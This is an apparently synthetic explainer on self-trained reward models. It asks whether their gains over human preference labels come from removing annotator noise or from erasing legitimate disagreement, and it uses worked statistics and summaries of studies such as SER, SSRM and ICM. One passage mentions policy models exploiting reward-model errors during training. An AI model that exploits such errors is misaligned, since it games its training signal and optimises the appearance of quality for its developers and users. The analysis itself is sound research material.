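# When self-training beats human labels: is noise removed or legitimate disagreement erased?

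## Human labels, self-training and the two explanations of a higher score

In self-training, a machine learning model learns from labels it produced itself, with few or no human labels. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use it because the usual method, paying people to read pairs of answers and mark the better one, is expensive. In several experiments since 2024, models trained largely or wholly on their own labels have scored higher than models of the same kind trained on the full set of human labels.

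Self-training could produce such a gain in two ways. People make mistakes when they label, and self-training may filter these out. People also want different things from an answer, and self-training may replace their differing views with the most common one. Filtering out mistakes is clearly an improvement, but keeping only the most common view means deciding whose view counts, and a developer who looks only at the score can make that decision without noticing.

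### How preferences become data

An annotator is a person who labels data. For language models, the annotator's most common task is to read a prompt and pick the better of two candidate answers. The prompt and its two answers form a preference pair.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic gathered an early dataset of this kind. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. They chose the more helpful and honest reply, and the conversation continued from there. The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but the researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and recorded the rest only as A or B, with equal weight. At one stage, about twenty workers had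 supplied roughly 80% of the data.

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes rating scales with five or eight steps, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer was preferred. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the other one, and sometimes both are wrong.

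Most pairs get only one label because labelling is expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000. A team with a fixed budget has to choose between more pairs and more opinions on each pair. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) studies this trade-off by comparing two ways to use 12,000 annotations, labelling 12,000 items once each or 4,000 items three times each. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) tested an algorithm that judges each worker by comparing the worker's labels with a model's predictions. With this algorithm, it was best to label as many items as possible once, provided that the workers were good enough. With an older algorithm, some repetition helped. "Good enough" means likely to give the right label, so the advice assumes that each item has a right label.

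When a dataset has several labels per item, developers usually reduce them to the most common one, the majority vote. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, call this the standard procedure for training on preferences. They released the individual labels for two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose public versions had contained only the combined labels. The original release of HelpSteer2 had also left out the pairs on which annotators disagreed most. Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025), in *Minority Reports*, try to predict which labels will contradict the majority, so that a project can avoid buying them. On two image datasets, their method cut more than 35% of the repeat labels and preserved over 99.9% of the majority votes, a real saving for projects that need only the majority vote.

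These habits limit what anyone can learn later about disagreement. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that some open datasets have a diverse pool of annotators, each of whom rated different items. Because only one person saw each pair, nobody can work out what share of people preferred answer A. Collecting one label per pair is common enough that *ResponseRank* (2025), which used the MultiPref dataset with its four labels per pair, kept one at random for training "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on people's judgments.) For testing, it used the majority vote.

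### From labels to a reward model

A reward model is trained on preference pairs to score answers to a prompt. Developers use the scores to judge other models, or to train them by rewarding answers that score well. A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the score as a single number.

The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a hidden positive strength, p, and sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). If the strength is written as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r), the fraction simplifies to

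P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Only the difference between the scores matters. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result.

A developer fits the model by adjusting it to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. For each recorded choice, the training program computes a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave that choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. A surprising label therefore changes the scores more than an expected one.

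Suppose four people judge the same pair and three pick A. Taken alone, this pair fits best when the formula gives A a 75% chance of being preferred, which happens at a score gap of log 3, about 1.1. If the developer first reduces the four labels to a majority vote, the dissenting label is lost, and the penalty keeps falling as the score gap widens. Only the need to fit other pairs and the short length of training then limit the gap.

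Even with all four labels, A's 75% share could have two explanations. The four people may all prefer A but each pick the wrong button a quarter of the time, or three-quarters of the population may always prefer A while the rest always prefer B. The Bradley–Terry formula assigns the same scores in both cases.

### Self-training and what it competes against

A pseudo-label is a label that a model assigns and that is then used as training data. In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) generated pseudo-labels with a typical self-training loop. They trained a reward model on 15% of a dataset of human-labelled pairs, then had it score the remaining pairs without seeing their human labels. They kept the pairs it scored most decisively, retrained it on those pseudo-labels, and repeated the cycle until it produced too few confident labels to continue.

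Other methods start without human labels. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, had a model judge each pair eight times and built the pseudo-label from those outputs and the pseudo-labels from earlier rounds. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, searched for a set of labels in which a language model could predict each label from all the others.

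To test self-training, researchers compare it with a human-labelled baseline, which is the same kind of model trained on the full set of human labels. They score both against reference labels, the held-out labels that a test counts as correct. The source of these reference labels varies, even within one study. For school mathematics, Wen and colleagues derived them from a benchmark's worked solutions. For helpfulness, they took a majority vote of four people, while the human-labelled baseline learned from one person's label per pair.

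In a "beats human labels" experiment, a self-trained model and a baseline model trained on human labels both label the same held-out items, and the self-trained model's labels match the reference labels more often.

### Removed noise or lost disagreement

Suppose an annotator is asked which of two answers to 17 × 6 is better, 102 or 112. She works out 102 but clicks on 112 by accident. If asked again the next day, she would choose 102. Her first choice is an example of label noise, meaning variation from slips, guessing or inattention that the same person would not reliably repeat. A self-trained model that marks 102 as the better answer has corrected her mistake, and she would welcome the correction.

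Zhang and colleagues reproduce a different kind of pair from the MultiPref data. A user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One reply spends 356 words on factors to consider, while the other says in 53 words that it depends on the recipient's taste. Zhang and colleagues attribute the annotators' disagreement on this pair to length. An annotator who likes thorough answers will pick the long reply each time, and one who likes brief answers will pick the short one. This is stable disagreement, because each side would make the same choice if asked again. Unless the instructions rank brevity above detail, or detail above brevity, the disagreement is also legitimate, meaning that neither side is wrong by the task's standard. If self-training labels every such pair in favour of the short reply, it discards the preference of the people who wanted the long one without correcting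 any mistake.

In a dataset with one label per pair, a misclick and a preference for long replies look the same, because each appears as a label that most people would not have chosen. Bai and colleagues agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63% of roughly 320 pairs, where chance would give 50%, and called this agreement poor. Careless clicking could explain the figure, and so could careful people disagreeing about what is helpful.

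An annotator's considered opinion may also be unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two datasets and found that the typical annotator routinely scored closely similar exchanges at least 15 points apart. Some of those gaps may reflect real differences between the exchanges, but they still make it unsafe to treat every dissenting label as a settled preference.

Both explanations could also hold within one dataset, on different items. HelpSteer2 contains possible examples of each. One prompt asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group, and one reply offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers, not generators. An annotator who preferred that reply probably missed the error. Another prompt asks about the difference between two regional styles of hot pot, and the replies differ in whether they use a numbered list or headings.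 Self-training could correct the label on the first prompt and override an annotator's formatting preference on the second, and the total score would combine both effects.

Each explanation has a line of research behind it, and *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) traces a shift from the older line to the newer. The older line, latent-truth models, goes back to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. These models assume each item has a hidden correct label and infer it together with each annotator's reliability. The newer line, perspectivism, holds that data, training and evaluation should keep annotators' differing judgments rather than reduce them to one label.

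### Fact, taste and value

Whether a dissenting label is a mistake depends on what the annotator had to judge. Lambert contrasts asking who is president of the United States with choosing between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. The question about the president has a factual answer, so annotators cannot legitimately disagree about it. When self-training scores higher than human labels on such tasks, the natural first guess is that it removed noise.

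Stable disagreement is still possible, because people's false beliefs persist. One item Wen and colleagues used from a test of common misconceptions is the claim that San Francisco and Los Angeles get less rain than Boston. The claim is true, but an annotator who thinks of San Francisco as a wet city will mark it false every time. If most annotators share the misconception, the majority vote is wrong too. Xu and Jurgens make the same point about experts, whom other annotators may outnumber. A model that moves closer to the majority on a factual task has usually, but not always, moved closer to the truth.

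Which goldfish poem is better is a matter of taste. A label reflects the reader's taste as well as the poem, and a reader who prefers the less popular poem is not misinformed. The question of which poem most readers prefer has a correct answer, and a company may have good reason to want it. But a developer would be wrong to treat the other readers' labels as mistaken answers to that question, because those readers were reporting their own preferences. A model also can't deduce an individual's taste from general knowledge. When Wen and colleagues invented a person who likes any poem that mentions the sun, their self-training method did no better than chance.

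Tasks of value depend on moral or social principles. (Lambert warns against confusing this sense of "value" with the one in reinforcement learning, where it means a numerical estimate of future reward.) For example, a MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically. One reply rejects the idea and the other begins to list methods. Annotators who disagree about this pair may each think the other is wrong, unlike readers who prefer different poems, and the outcome affects an animal that has no say. Giving every user the reply they like would not settle the matter. Philosophers disagree about whether such questions have correct answers, so the choice between the two explanations of a higher score depends partly on a disagreement about ethics. Experiments tend to ignore this. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) trained a reward model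 on pseudo-labels to pick the more morally reasonable reply and reported its accuracy on a held-out test set, as one would for arithmetic.

Real datasets mix all three kinds, often within one pair. For example, a reply can be longer, ruder and wrong about a date. Instructions to annotators can also move a pair from one kind to another. If the guidelines require annotators to prefer the shorter of two correct answers, picking the longer one is a mistake rather than a matter of taste. Bai and colleagues left the meaning of "helpful" largely to their workers, so a worker who preferred long replies was still following the instructions.

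## What a score above the human baseline measures

The score in a "beats human labels" experiment is the rate of agreement with the reference labels. Mistakes and differences of opinion both lower agreement between people, and they can lower it by the same amount. A model can then beat the human annotators by the same margin, whichever the cause.

### Two datasets, one set of scores

The error dataset is a hypothetical dataset in which annotators disagree only because they make mistakes. Each item is an arithmetic problem with two candidate answers, one right and one wrong. The annotators all want to pick the right answer, but they are tired, and each independently picks the wrong one 30% of the time.

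In a hypothetical opinion dataset, each item is a pair of poems and nobody misclicks. On every pair, 70% of people prefer one poem and 30% prefer the other. The minority consists of different people each time, so a person's choice on one pair doesn't help predict their choice on the next.

Suppose two randomly chosen annotators label the same item. In the error dataset, both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Since there is only one wrong answer, two wrong annotators also agree, which brings total agreement to 58%. In the opinion dataset, both prefer the more popular poem with probability 0.49 and the less popular one with probability 0.09, so they also agree 58% of the time.

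A model that always gives the more common answer matches a randomly chosen annotator 70% of the time in both datasets, 12 points more often than another annotator would. In the error dataset, it scores higher because it avoids mistakes that people make. In the opinion dataset, no answer is a mistake, and the model scores higher because it never gives the minority answer, even though some people hold that taste and report it.

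Many tests use a majority vote as the reference. With five annotators, the more common answer wins the vote when at least three of them give it. All five do so with probability 0.7⁵ = 0.168, exactly four with probability 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360, and exactly three with probability 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309. The total is 0.837, so the model matches the majority vote about 84% of the time. A sixth annotator, from outside the panel, matches it about 63% of the time, when she and the panel both give the more common answer (0.7 × 0.837 = 0.586) or both give the rarer one (0.3 × 0.163 = 0.049). One of the original five would match it about 75% of the time, because her own label counts towards the vote.

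The same calculation for other panels gives the figures below, which hold in both datasets.

| Reference labels | Model that always gives the more common answer | One further annotator |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 70% | 58% |
| Majority of three | 78% | 61% |
| Majority of five | 84% | 63% |
| Majority of a very large panel | 100% | 70% |

The model's lead grows from 12 points to 30 as the panel gets larger, although neither the model nor the annotators have changed. A majority vote of four annotators, which Wen and colleagues used for helpfulness, gives the same figures as a majority vote of three if a coin toss settles ties.

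If each person labels each item once, every sequence of labels also has the same probability in both datasets. For example, the probability that only the third of four people gives the rarer answer is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 10%, in both. No statistic computed from the labels can therefore distinguish the error dataset from the opinion dataset. Anyone who read the items could, because one dataset contains sums and the other contains poems. Reading the item is much harder to rely on when a reply is long, rude and wrong about a date, because people's labels could differ through error or opinion.

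In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) compare labeling an item to drawing a ball from an urn. If 80% of people would label the item positive, the urn holds eight orange balls and two blue ones. The balls can represent either a range of valid opinions or error-prone attempts to identify one hidden truth. Suppose 90% of moderators say that one post breaks a forum's rules and 60% say so of another. The first post is the worse violation if the labels are valid opinions, but if there is a hidden truth, both posts may break the rules equally, with the first violation just easier to spot.

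The datasets match only if the minority changes from one pair of poems to the next. If the same 30% of people dissented on every pair, any two dissenters would always agree, and a researcher with many labels per person would soon find the group. A researcher with only a few labels per person, or no record of who gave which label, could miss even this group.

### Asking the same person again

A second label from the same person distinguishes the two datasets. In the error dataset, an annotator makes independent mistakes each time, so she agrees with her own earlier answer no more often than with another annotator's, 58% of the time. In the opinion dataset, she repeats her earlier answer 100% of the time.

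Real annotators probably combine slips with stable preferences, and the repeat figure then shows how much of each there is. If a person slips at rate e, her two answers agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so self-agreement of 82% means that she slips 10% of the time. If 70% of all labels still go to the more common answer, and a share d of people prefer that answer, then d × 0.9 + (1 − d) × 0.1 = 0.7, which gives d = 0.75. The remaining quarter of people prefer the other answer. They give three-quarters of the dissenting labels, and the rest are slips by people who prefer the more common answer.

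High self-agreement does not show that a dissenting label is legitimate. People repeat false beliefs as reliably as they repeat preferences, and an annotator who remembers her earlier answer may repeat it to be consistent. Low self-agreement is easier to interpret, because a label that the annotator would often reverse is weak evidence of what she wants.

### What the reference labels reward

What "better than human" means depends on the reference labels. If the reference is one randomly chosen person's label, a model is better than human when its answers match that label more often than another person's would. Its expected score on each item is the share of people who agree with it. If the reference is the majority vote of a large panel, the model gets full credit for the most common answer and none for any other.

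The choice between scoring a model against one person's label and scoring it against a majority vote matters most on contested items. Suppose people divide 55 to 45 on a pair, and self-training moves a model from the less popular answer to the more popular one. Its expected agreement with one person rises from 45% to 55%, while its agreement with the majority of a very large panel rises from 0 to 100%, a gain ten times as large. On a pair where people divide 95 to 5, the two gains are nearly equal, at 90 and 100 percentage points. A developer who tests against majority votes therefore gives extra weight to the items on which legitimate disagreement is most likely.

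Scoring models against a majority vote instead of against individual people can reverse their ranking. Take 100 items, of which 40 divide people 95 to 5 and 60 divide them 55 to 45. Model X gives the popular answer on the 40 clear items and the unpopular one on the 60 close items, and model Y does the opposite. X agrees with a randomly chosen person on 65% of items and Y on 35%. Against the majority vote of a very large panel, X scores 40% and Y 60%. Resnick and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur whenever the reference is a vote of more than one person and the labels are valid opinions. For such tasks, they recommend scoring a model against each person separately and averaging the scores.

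They do not extend the recommendation to every task with a true answer. If every wrong answer does the same harm, however obvious the error, they advise developers to get the true answer, for instance from a biopsy that confirms or rules out a tumour. A panel of any size would be an unsafe substitute. Suppose the human reference labels are wrong on 10% of items. A perfect model would score 90% against them. A model that shared all of those errors and made its own on another 10% of items would also score 90%, though it would be right only 80% of the time. This is a risk for self-trained models, which may have learned popular misconceptions from the same public that labels the test.

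Their advice on matters of opinion also has a weakness, which they acknowledge, because it assumes that each label reports what the person really thinks. If people sometimes click the wrong button, averaging over individuals no longer gives an unbiased estimate of how well the model matches their opinions.

Some developers use expert raters instead. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) takes the majority vote of expert raters as the correct answer to each comparison. Experts may make fewer mistakes on sums than other people, so a model that agrees with them more is probably right more often. But experts judging poems are another group of readers, whose tastes may differ from the public's, so a model could come to agree more with experts and less with most users. Bavaresco (2025) found that agreement between language models and human judges varied with the judges'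 expertise and with the property they were judging. Developers who claim that a model beats humans therefore need to specify which group of people they compared it with.

The model and the people also need to be scored against the same reference. In the two imagined datasets, a developer could report that the model matches a majority of five 84% of the time while two people match each other 58% of the time. About 5 points of that 26-point lead come from comparing the model with a majority label, which is more stable than one person's label. Resnick and colleagues warn against such comparisons.

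### How many people a model is worth

An agreement rate alone is little help to a manager deciding whether to replace human moderators with a model. Resnick and colleagues convert it into a number of people, which they call rater equivalence. They set aside one person's labels as the reference, combine the labels of a panel drawn from the other people, and measure how well the combination predicts the reference. They repeat this with many random draws and different panel sizes to get a curve that normally rises as the panel grows. The model's rater equivalence is the panel size at which the curve reaches the model's score. It can be a fraction, so 1.96 raters means two people on 96% of items and one on the rest.

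They recalculated three earlier results this way. A classifier that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments was worth 4.24 raters, or 7.63 after its stated probabilities were adjusted to match observed frequencies. Its developers had reported that it beat groups of three people and lost to groups of five. The developers had used a majority of ten as the reference, but also a different sample of comments, so the choice of reference explains only part of the difference. A classifier that rated the credibility of news events was worth 0.48 raters. Reddit votes were worth 2.39 raters for predicting which of two images people would prefer, although most of the images had received hundreds or thousands of votes.

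The figure depends on how well the researchers combine the panel's labels, and combining them poorly can make a model look superhuman. For the Reddit images they used a method that learns from the rest of the dataset how often, for example, a two-to-one vote for an image is followed by another vote in favour. When they instead treated the raw share of votes as a probability, small panels made far too confident predictions, and the Reddit votes came out equivalent to 11.41 raters instead of 2.39.

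Rater equivalence cannot separate noise from disagreement either. In both imagined datasets, one person's label matches another person's 58% of the time, a majority vote of three people matches it 61% of the time, and a majority vote of five matches it 63% of the time. Larger panels get closer to the model's 70% but never reach it, so the model's rater equivalence is infinite. It gets this score by always giving the right answer to the sums in one dataset and always picking the more popular poem in the other.

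### People and models compared in 2023

By 2023, language models agreed with majority votes about as often as individual people did. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, prompted OpenAI's models to choose between pairs of answers, as a cheap substitute for crowdworkers. Their pool of 13 simulated annotators matched the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a fourth person and 68% for one GPT-4 prompt. *AlpacaEval*, a related evaluation tool, lists 69.2% for its GPT-4 evaluator and 65.7% for a single person. It used about 650 pairs with four human labels each, and calculated both figures by comparing one label with the most common of three human labels.

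Dubois and colleagues selected their annotators by testing 34 crowdworkers on 25 questions and keeping the 16 who agreed with the researchers' answers more than 70% of the time. They later dropped a worker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. A worker clicking at random would agree that often, but so could one judging carefully by standards unrelated to GPT-4's.

If people split in the same proportion on every pair in *AlpacaEval*, a human score of 65.7% would correspond to a split of about 74 to 26. A model that always gave the more popular answer would then score about 83%, 17 points above the human figure. Always choosing the longer answer, regardless of content, scores 62.2%, which is close to the human figure and above ChatGPT's 57.3%.

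*AlpacaEval* also splits each annotator's errors into bias and variance, but defines both differently from standard statistics. Bias is how often an annotator's most common answer over four attempts differs from the most common answer of four people. Variance is how often a single answer differs from the most common of three others.

| Annotator | Agreement with human majority | Bias | Variance |
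|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 65.7% | 0 | 34.3% |
| GPT-4 evaluator | 69.2% | 28.4% | 14.6% |
| Always choose the longer answer | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0 |

The definitions do not support calling people unbiased but erratic, or GPT-4 steady but biased. The human bias is zero because the calculation compares the four people's majority vote with itself. A second panel of four people would not score zero. With a 74 to 26 split, each panel's vote goes to the more popular answer about 83% of the time, so two panels agree on 0.83² + 0.17² = 72% of pairs and differ on 28%. They would differ more often if some pairs were more divisive than others. GPT-4's bias of 28.4% is therefore about what a second human panel would show.

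The variance column measures how much GPT-4's answers change when a researcher asks again, perhaps with the two candidates in a different order, whereas for people it measures how much different individuals disagree. The human figure comparable to GPT-4's 14.6% would be how much one person's answers change between two occasions, which the table doesn't report. Human variance by the table's method would be 39% in both the error dataset and the opinion dataset.

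Dubois and colleagues treated part of the human variation as noise and imitated it by flipping 25% of their simulated labels at random. They had noticed that a model trained on human preferences improves at first and then gets worse, as it learns to exploit errors in the reward model. Their simulation reproduced this decline only when they added the random flips. The flips could represent disagreement as well as mistakes, because a 25% minority, made up of different people on each pair, would give the training program the same kind of labels as a 25% chance of a flip.

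They also tested the labels by training models on them. Crowdworkers compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, and preferred the model trained on human labels 55% of the time, the one trained on GPT-4's labels 50% of the time, and the one trained on deliberately noisy labels 43% of the time, slightly below the 44% for the model before this training. GPT-4's consistency was thus an advantage over random noise. The human labels still produced the best model, although a single person agreed with the majority no more often than GPT-4 did. Since people from the same pool had supplied the human labels and judged the results, the labels may have reflected that pool's particular preferences as well as general quality.

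### Where models stayed below the human figure

Much stronger models have since done worse than people on a harder kind of judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The best model in the August 2026 results, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. All the other models scored within the range that guessing could produce.

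The reference labels came from ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. Baig and colleagues built 92 pairs from these scores. The correct answer for each pair is the preference of one researcher, who had reported strong confidence about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart.

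To estimate the human figure, they used scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person. Often no such researcher had scored both proposals, so they compared one researcher's score for the first with another's score for the second. This probably underestimates agreement a little, because people use a five-point scale differently. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

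The 77% also depends on which pairs were kept. Before discussion, researchers agreed on only 53% of preferences across all confidence levels, close to the 50% a model would get by guessing. Among confident preferences after discussion, agreement was 68%, and requiring the two-point gap raised it further. Across all confidence levels, agreement fell from 53% to 49% after discussion, rising only for preferences held with strong confidence. Choosing clear cases gives a fairer test of whether a model can match expert judgment, but it leaves out most of the pairs on which experts are divided.

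Fable 5 fell short partly because it applied the wrong standard. Baig and colleagues had asked both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models often judged on that basis anyway. On the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts, Fable 5 scored 69%. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

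In a comment about *TASTE* on the web forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the human figure may also be too low. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, which is little time to form a considered opinion.

Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort the disagreements in the recorded discussions by cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work on new problems. In 21% the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. With more time, closer reading would remove the misreadings, and experiments might settle some of the factual expectations. Two researchers who value novelty differently could still prefer different proposals even then,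 and a model can agree with only one of them on those pairs.

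## How self-training produces labels that outperform human ones

A model retrained on all of its own labels performs just as it did before, according to *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The labels contain only what the model already predicts, so it seems to have nothing to learn from them. Methods that do produce gains either keep only the labels that the model gives with most confidence or look for a set of labels that are consistent with one another.

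### Growing a reward model from a small seed

Self-Evolved Reward Learning (SER), a method by Huang and colleagues, relies on a reward model's confidence. They train a seed reward model on 15% of the pairs, then use the formula 1 / (1 + exp(−r)) to convert each of its scores r to a number between 0 and 1. They treat this number as the probability that the answer is good.

The program then looks for pairs with one answer scored above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. If it finds enough of them (600 on one dataset), it labels the higher-scoring answer as the better one and retrains the reward model on these pairs and the earlier training data. When such pairs run short, it looks for pairs whose scores differ by at least 0.3, which can include two good answers, such as ones scored 0.95 and 0.60. Training stops when those pairs run short too.

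These thresholds are loose. Two answers at 0.56 and 0.44 pass the first test, although the reward model barely separates them. Huang and colleagues also tried stricter values, up to 0.75 and 0.25 for the first test and 0.5 for the second, and found that the loosest setting gave the most consistent improvement. Retraining does not account for how narrowly a pair qualified. The penalty disappears only when the chosen answer outscores the other by the same fixed margin for every pair. A later section discusses how this affects divided opinion.

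Suppose the seed model labels 60% of all pairs correctly, but 75% of the pairs it scores most decisively. Training on the decisive pairs gives it labels that are more accurate than its average. If it learns from them that answers which ignore the question usually lose, it can apply that pattern to pairs it scored less decisively.

Huang and colleagues also offer a proof that accuracy never falls from one round to the next. They assume that every answer has a true label, good or bad, that the seed model beats chance, and that its confident labels are right more than half the time. The conclusion doesn't follow from these assumptions, because a model that is right on 70% of pairs, but on only 60% of those it labels confidently, meets them and could still get worse when retrained on its confident labels. In their experiments, the first round added 4.5 points on average, but one model lost accuracy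 in the second.

### Where the pseudo-labels won

Huang and colleagues compared three models on four datasets. In the table, "seed" is the accuracy of the reward model before self-training, and "all labels" is the accuracy of the baseline trained on every label.

| Dataset | Source of its labels | Model | Seed | SER | All labels | SER's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | Llama 3 8B | 56.90 | 68.56 | 70.45 | −1.89 |
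| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | Mistral 7B | 56.01 | 68.10 | 67.97 | +0.13 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | Llama 2 13B | 59.47 | 70.26 | 71.11 | −0.85 |
| Summarize | Annotators | Llama 3 8B | 58.01 | 68.42 | 68.61 | −0.19 |
| Summarize | Annotators | Mistral 7B | 55.84 | 65.49 | 63.56 | +1.93 |
| Summarize | Annotators | Llama 2 13B | 63.20 | 69.19 | 71.30 | −2.11 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B | 62.54 | 74.46 | 73.92 | +0.54 |
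| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Mistral 7B | 61.40 | 70.00 | 71.30 | −1.30 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Llama 2 13B | 66.50 | 72.69 | 74.53 | −1.84 |
| StackOverflow | Users' votes | Llama 3 8B | 69.00 | 70.80 | 69.00 | +1.80 |
| StackOverflow | Users' votes | Mistral 7B | 68.80 | 70.10 | 70.40 | −0.30 |
| StackOverflow | Users' votes | Llama 2 13B | 65.10 | 69.20 | 68.70 | +0.50 |

SER beat the full set of labels in five of the twelve combinations, by 0.13 to 1.93 points, but trailed by 0.3 points on average. The win on UltraFeedback was over labels from GPT-4, not from human annotators. On StackOverflow, a programming site, the labels come from users' votes on answers. Llama 3 8B scored 69% there with 15% of the labels and with all of them, so more votes of the same kind had stopped helping that model, whether or not the votes were noisy.

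The remaining datasets are HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data that Bai and colleagues collected, and Summarize, a set of summaries. SER won two of the six comparisons on these, both with Mistral 7B. Huang and colleagues report a single accuracy for each combination of model and dataset. Even with 5,000 test pairs, random variation in which pairs were selected would shift each score by about 0.6 points, so a lead of 0.13 points can't be distinguished from chance.

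The test labels came from the same sources as the training labels. On HH-RLHF, a reward model scores a point when it ranks the answer a crowdworker chose above the one they rejected. SER therefore did not benefit from majority-vote test labels on that dataset, unlike the ICM method described below.

SER also relied on more human judgment than the 15% figure suggests. Before training any reward model, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each language model on the preferred answers from a separate 30% of the dataset, so self-training began from a model that people's preferences had already influenced. The pairs for reward modelling made up another 65%, and SER started with human labels for 15% of those, or about a tenth of the whole dataset. In total, SER drew on labellers' choices for roughly 40% of the data. The baseline had the same fine-tuning, so the comparison is still fair.

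A further test on HH-RLHF with Llama 3 8B is more favourable to pseudo-labels. With 60% of the human labels and SER for the rest, accuracy reached 71.83%, compared with 70.45% for all the human labels. Accuracy therefore improved when the model's own labels replaced the other 40% of the human labels and low-confidence pairs were left out. The replaced human labels could have been careless or merely unusual, and the score would rise in either case. When Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the 15% seed, accuracy was 67.64%, less than one percentage point below the result with a human seed.

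### A stricter filter, and pairs with a known answer

He et al. ran a similar loop, Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling (SSRM), with a stricter filter that keeps a pseudo-label only when the model gives it a probability of at least 0.8. They tested the results on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. Llama 3 8B started with a sixteenth of the labels and rose from 68.83% to 84.19%, compared with 86.21% when trained on all the labels. Gemma 2B, a smaller model from Google, started with a quarter and rose from 52.44% to 62.54%, compared with 65.76% when trained on all of them. Self-training closed 88% of the gap for Llama and 76% for Gemma, but did not beat training on all the labels in either case.

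They also applied the loop to PairRM, a small model built by other developers to compare answers, without giving it any new human labels. Its average accuracy rose from 58% to 70%, but its accuracy on the benchmark's hard chat questions fell from 53% to 43%. He and colleagues attribute a similar loss in Gemma to length, because the benchmark's ordinary chat questions favour long answers and its hard ones favour simple answers. If the same explanation holds for PairRM, self-training strengthened its tendency to favour long answers, with no new human labels to support the change.

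Another approach is to create pairs of answers where the better one is already known. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer a user's request, then write a related but different request and answer that one well. The second answer is a poor reply to the original request, so the first should be better. A judge model then compared the two answers up to 15 times, writing out its reasoning each time. Wang and colleagues kept one piece of reasoning that reached the right verdict, discarded the pair if there was none, and trained the judge on what remained. They repeated this for five rounds.

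Self-training raised the judge, Llama 3 70B, from 75.4% to 88.3% on RewardBench. The same kind of judge trained on about 10,000 human-labelled examples from HelpSteer2 scored 85.6%. But a classifier that Nvidia trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%, so the result depended on both the human labels and how developers used them.

The self-taught judge improved only from 77.8% to 78.9% on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with people's choices between answers. Wang and colleagues had trained it to notice when an answer misses the question. Missing the question is an error by almost anyone's standard, so correcting it removes noise. Their training pairs contained no information about which of two good answers people prefer, so the small gain on MT-Bench is unsurprising.

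### Searching for labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the method of Wen and colleagues, starts from a pretrained model, one that has only learned to predict text. It turns a task into claims to mark true or false, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". It then searches for the set of labels D with the highest score

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D).

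P(D) measures how well the labels predict one another. For each item, the program puts all the other items and their labels into the model's prompt as examples, then reads off the probability the model gives to the item's own label. P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, so it is at most zero, and values closer to zero are better. I(D) counts contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The constant α sets how much P(D) counts relative to I(D).

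This example uses four claims about which reply to a question is better. The first question asks for the capital of Australia, and claims 1 and 2 are that "Canberra" beats "Sydney" and that "Sydney" beats "Canberra". The second asks how many days a leap year has, and claims 3 and 4 are that "366" beats "365" and that "365" beats "366". The probabilities below are invented, and α is 1.

| Labels for the four claims | Probability of each label, given the rest | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
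|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, true, true, true | 0.9 | −0.42 | 4 | −4.42 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.8 | −0.89 | 0 | −0.89 |
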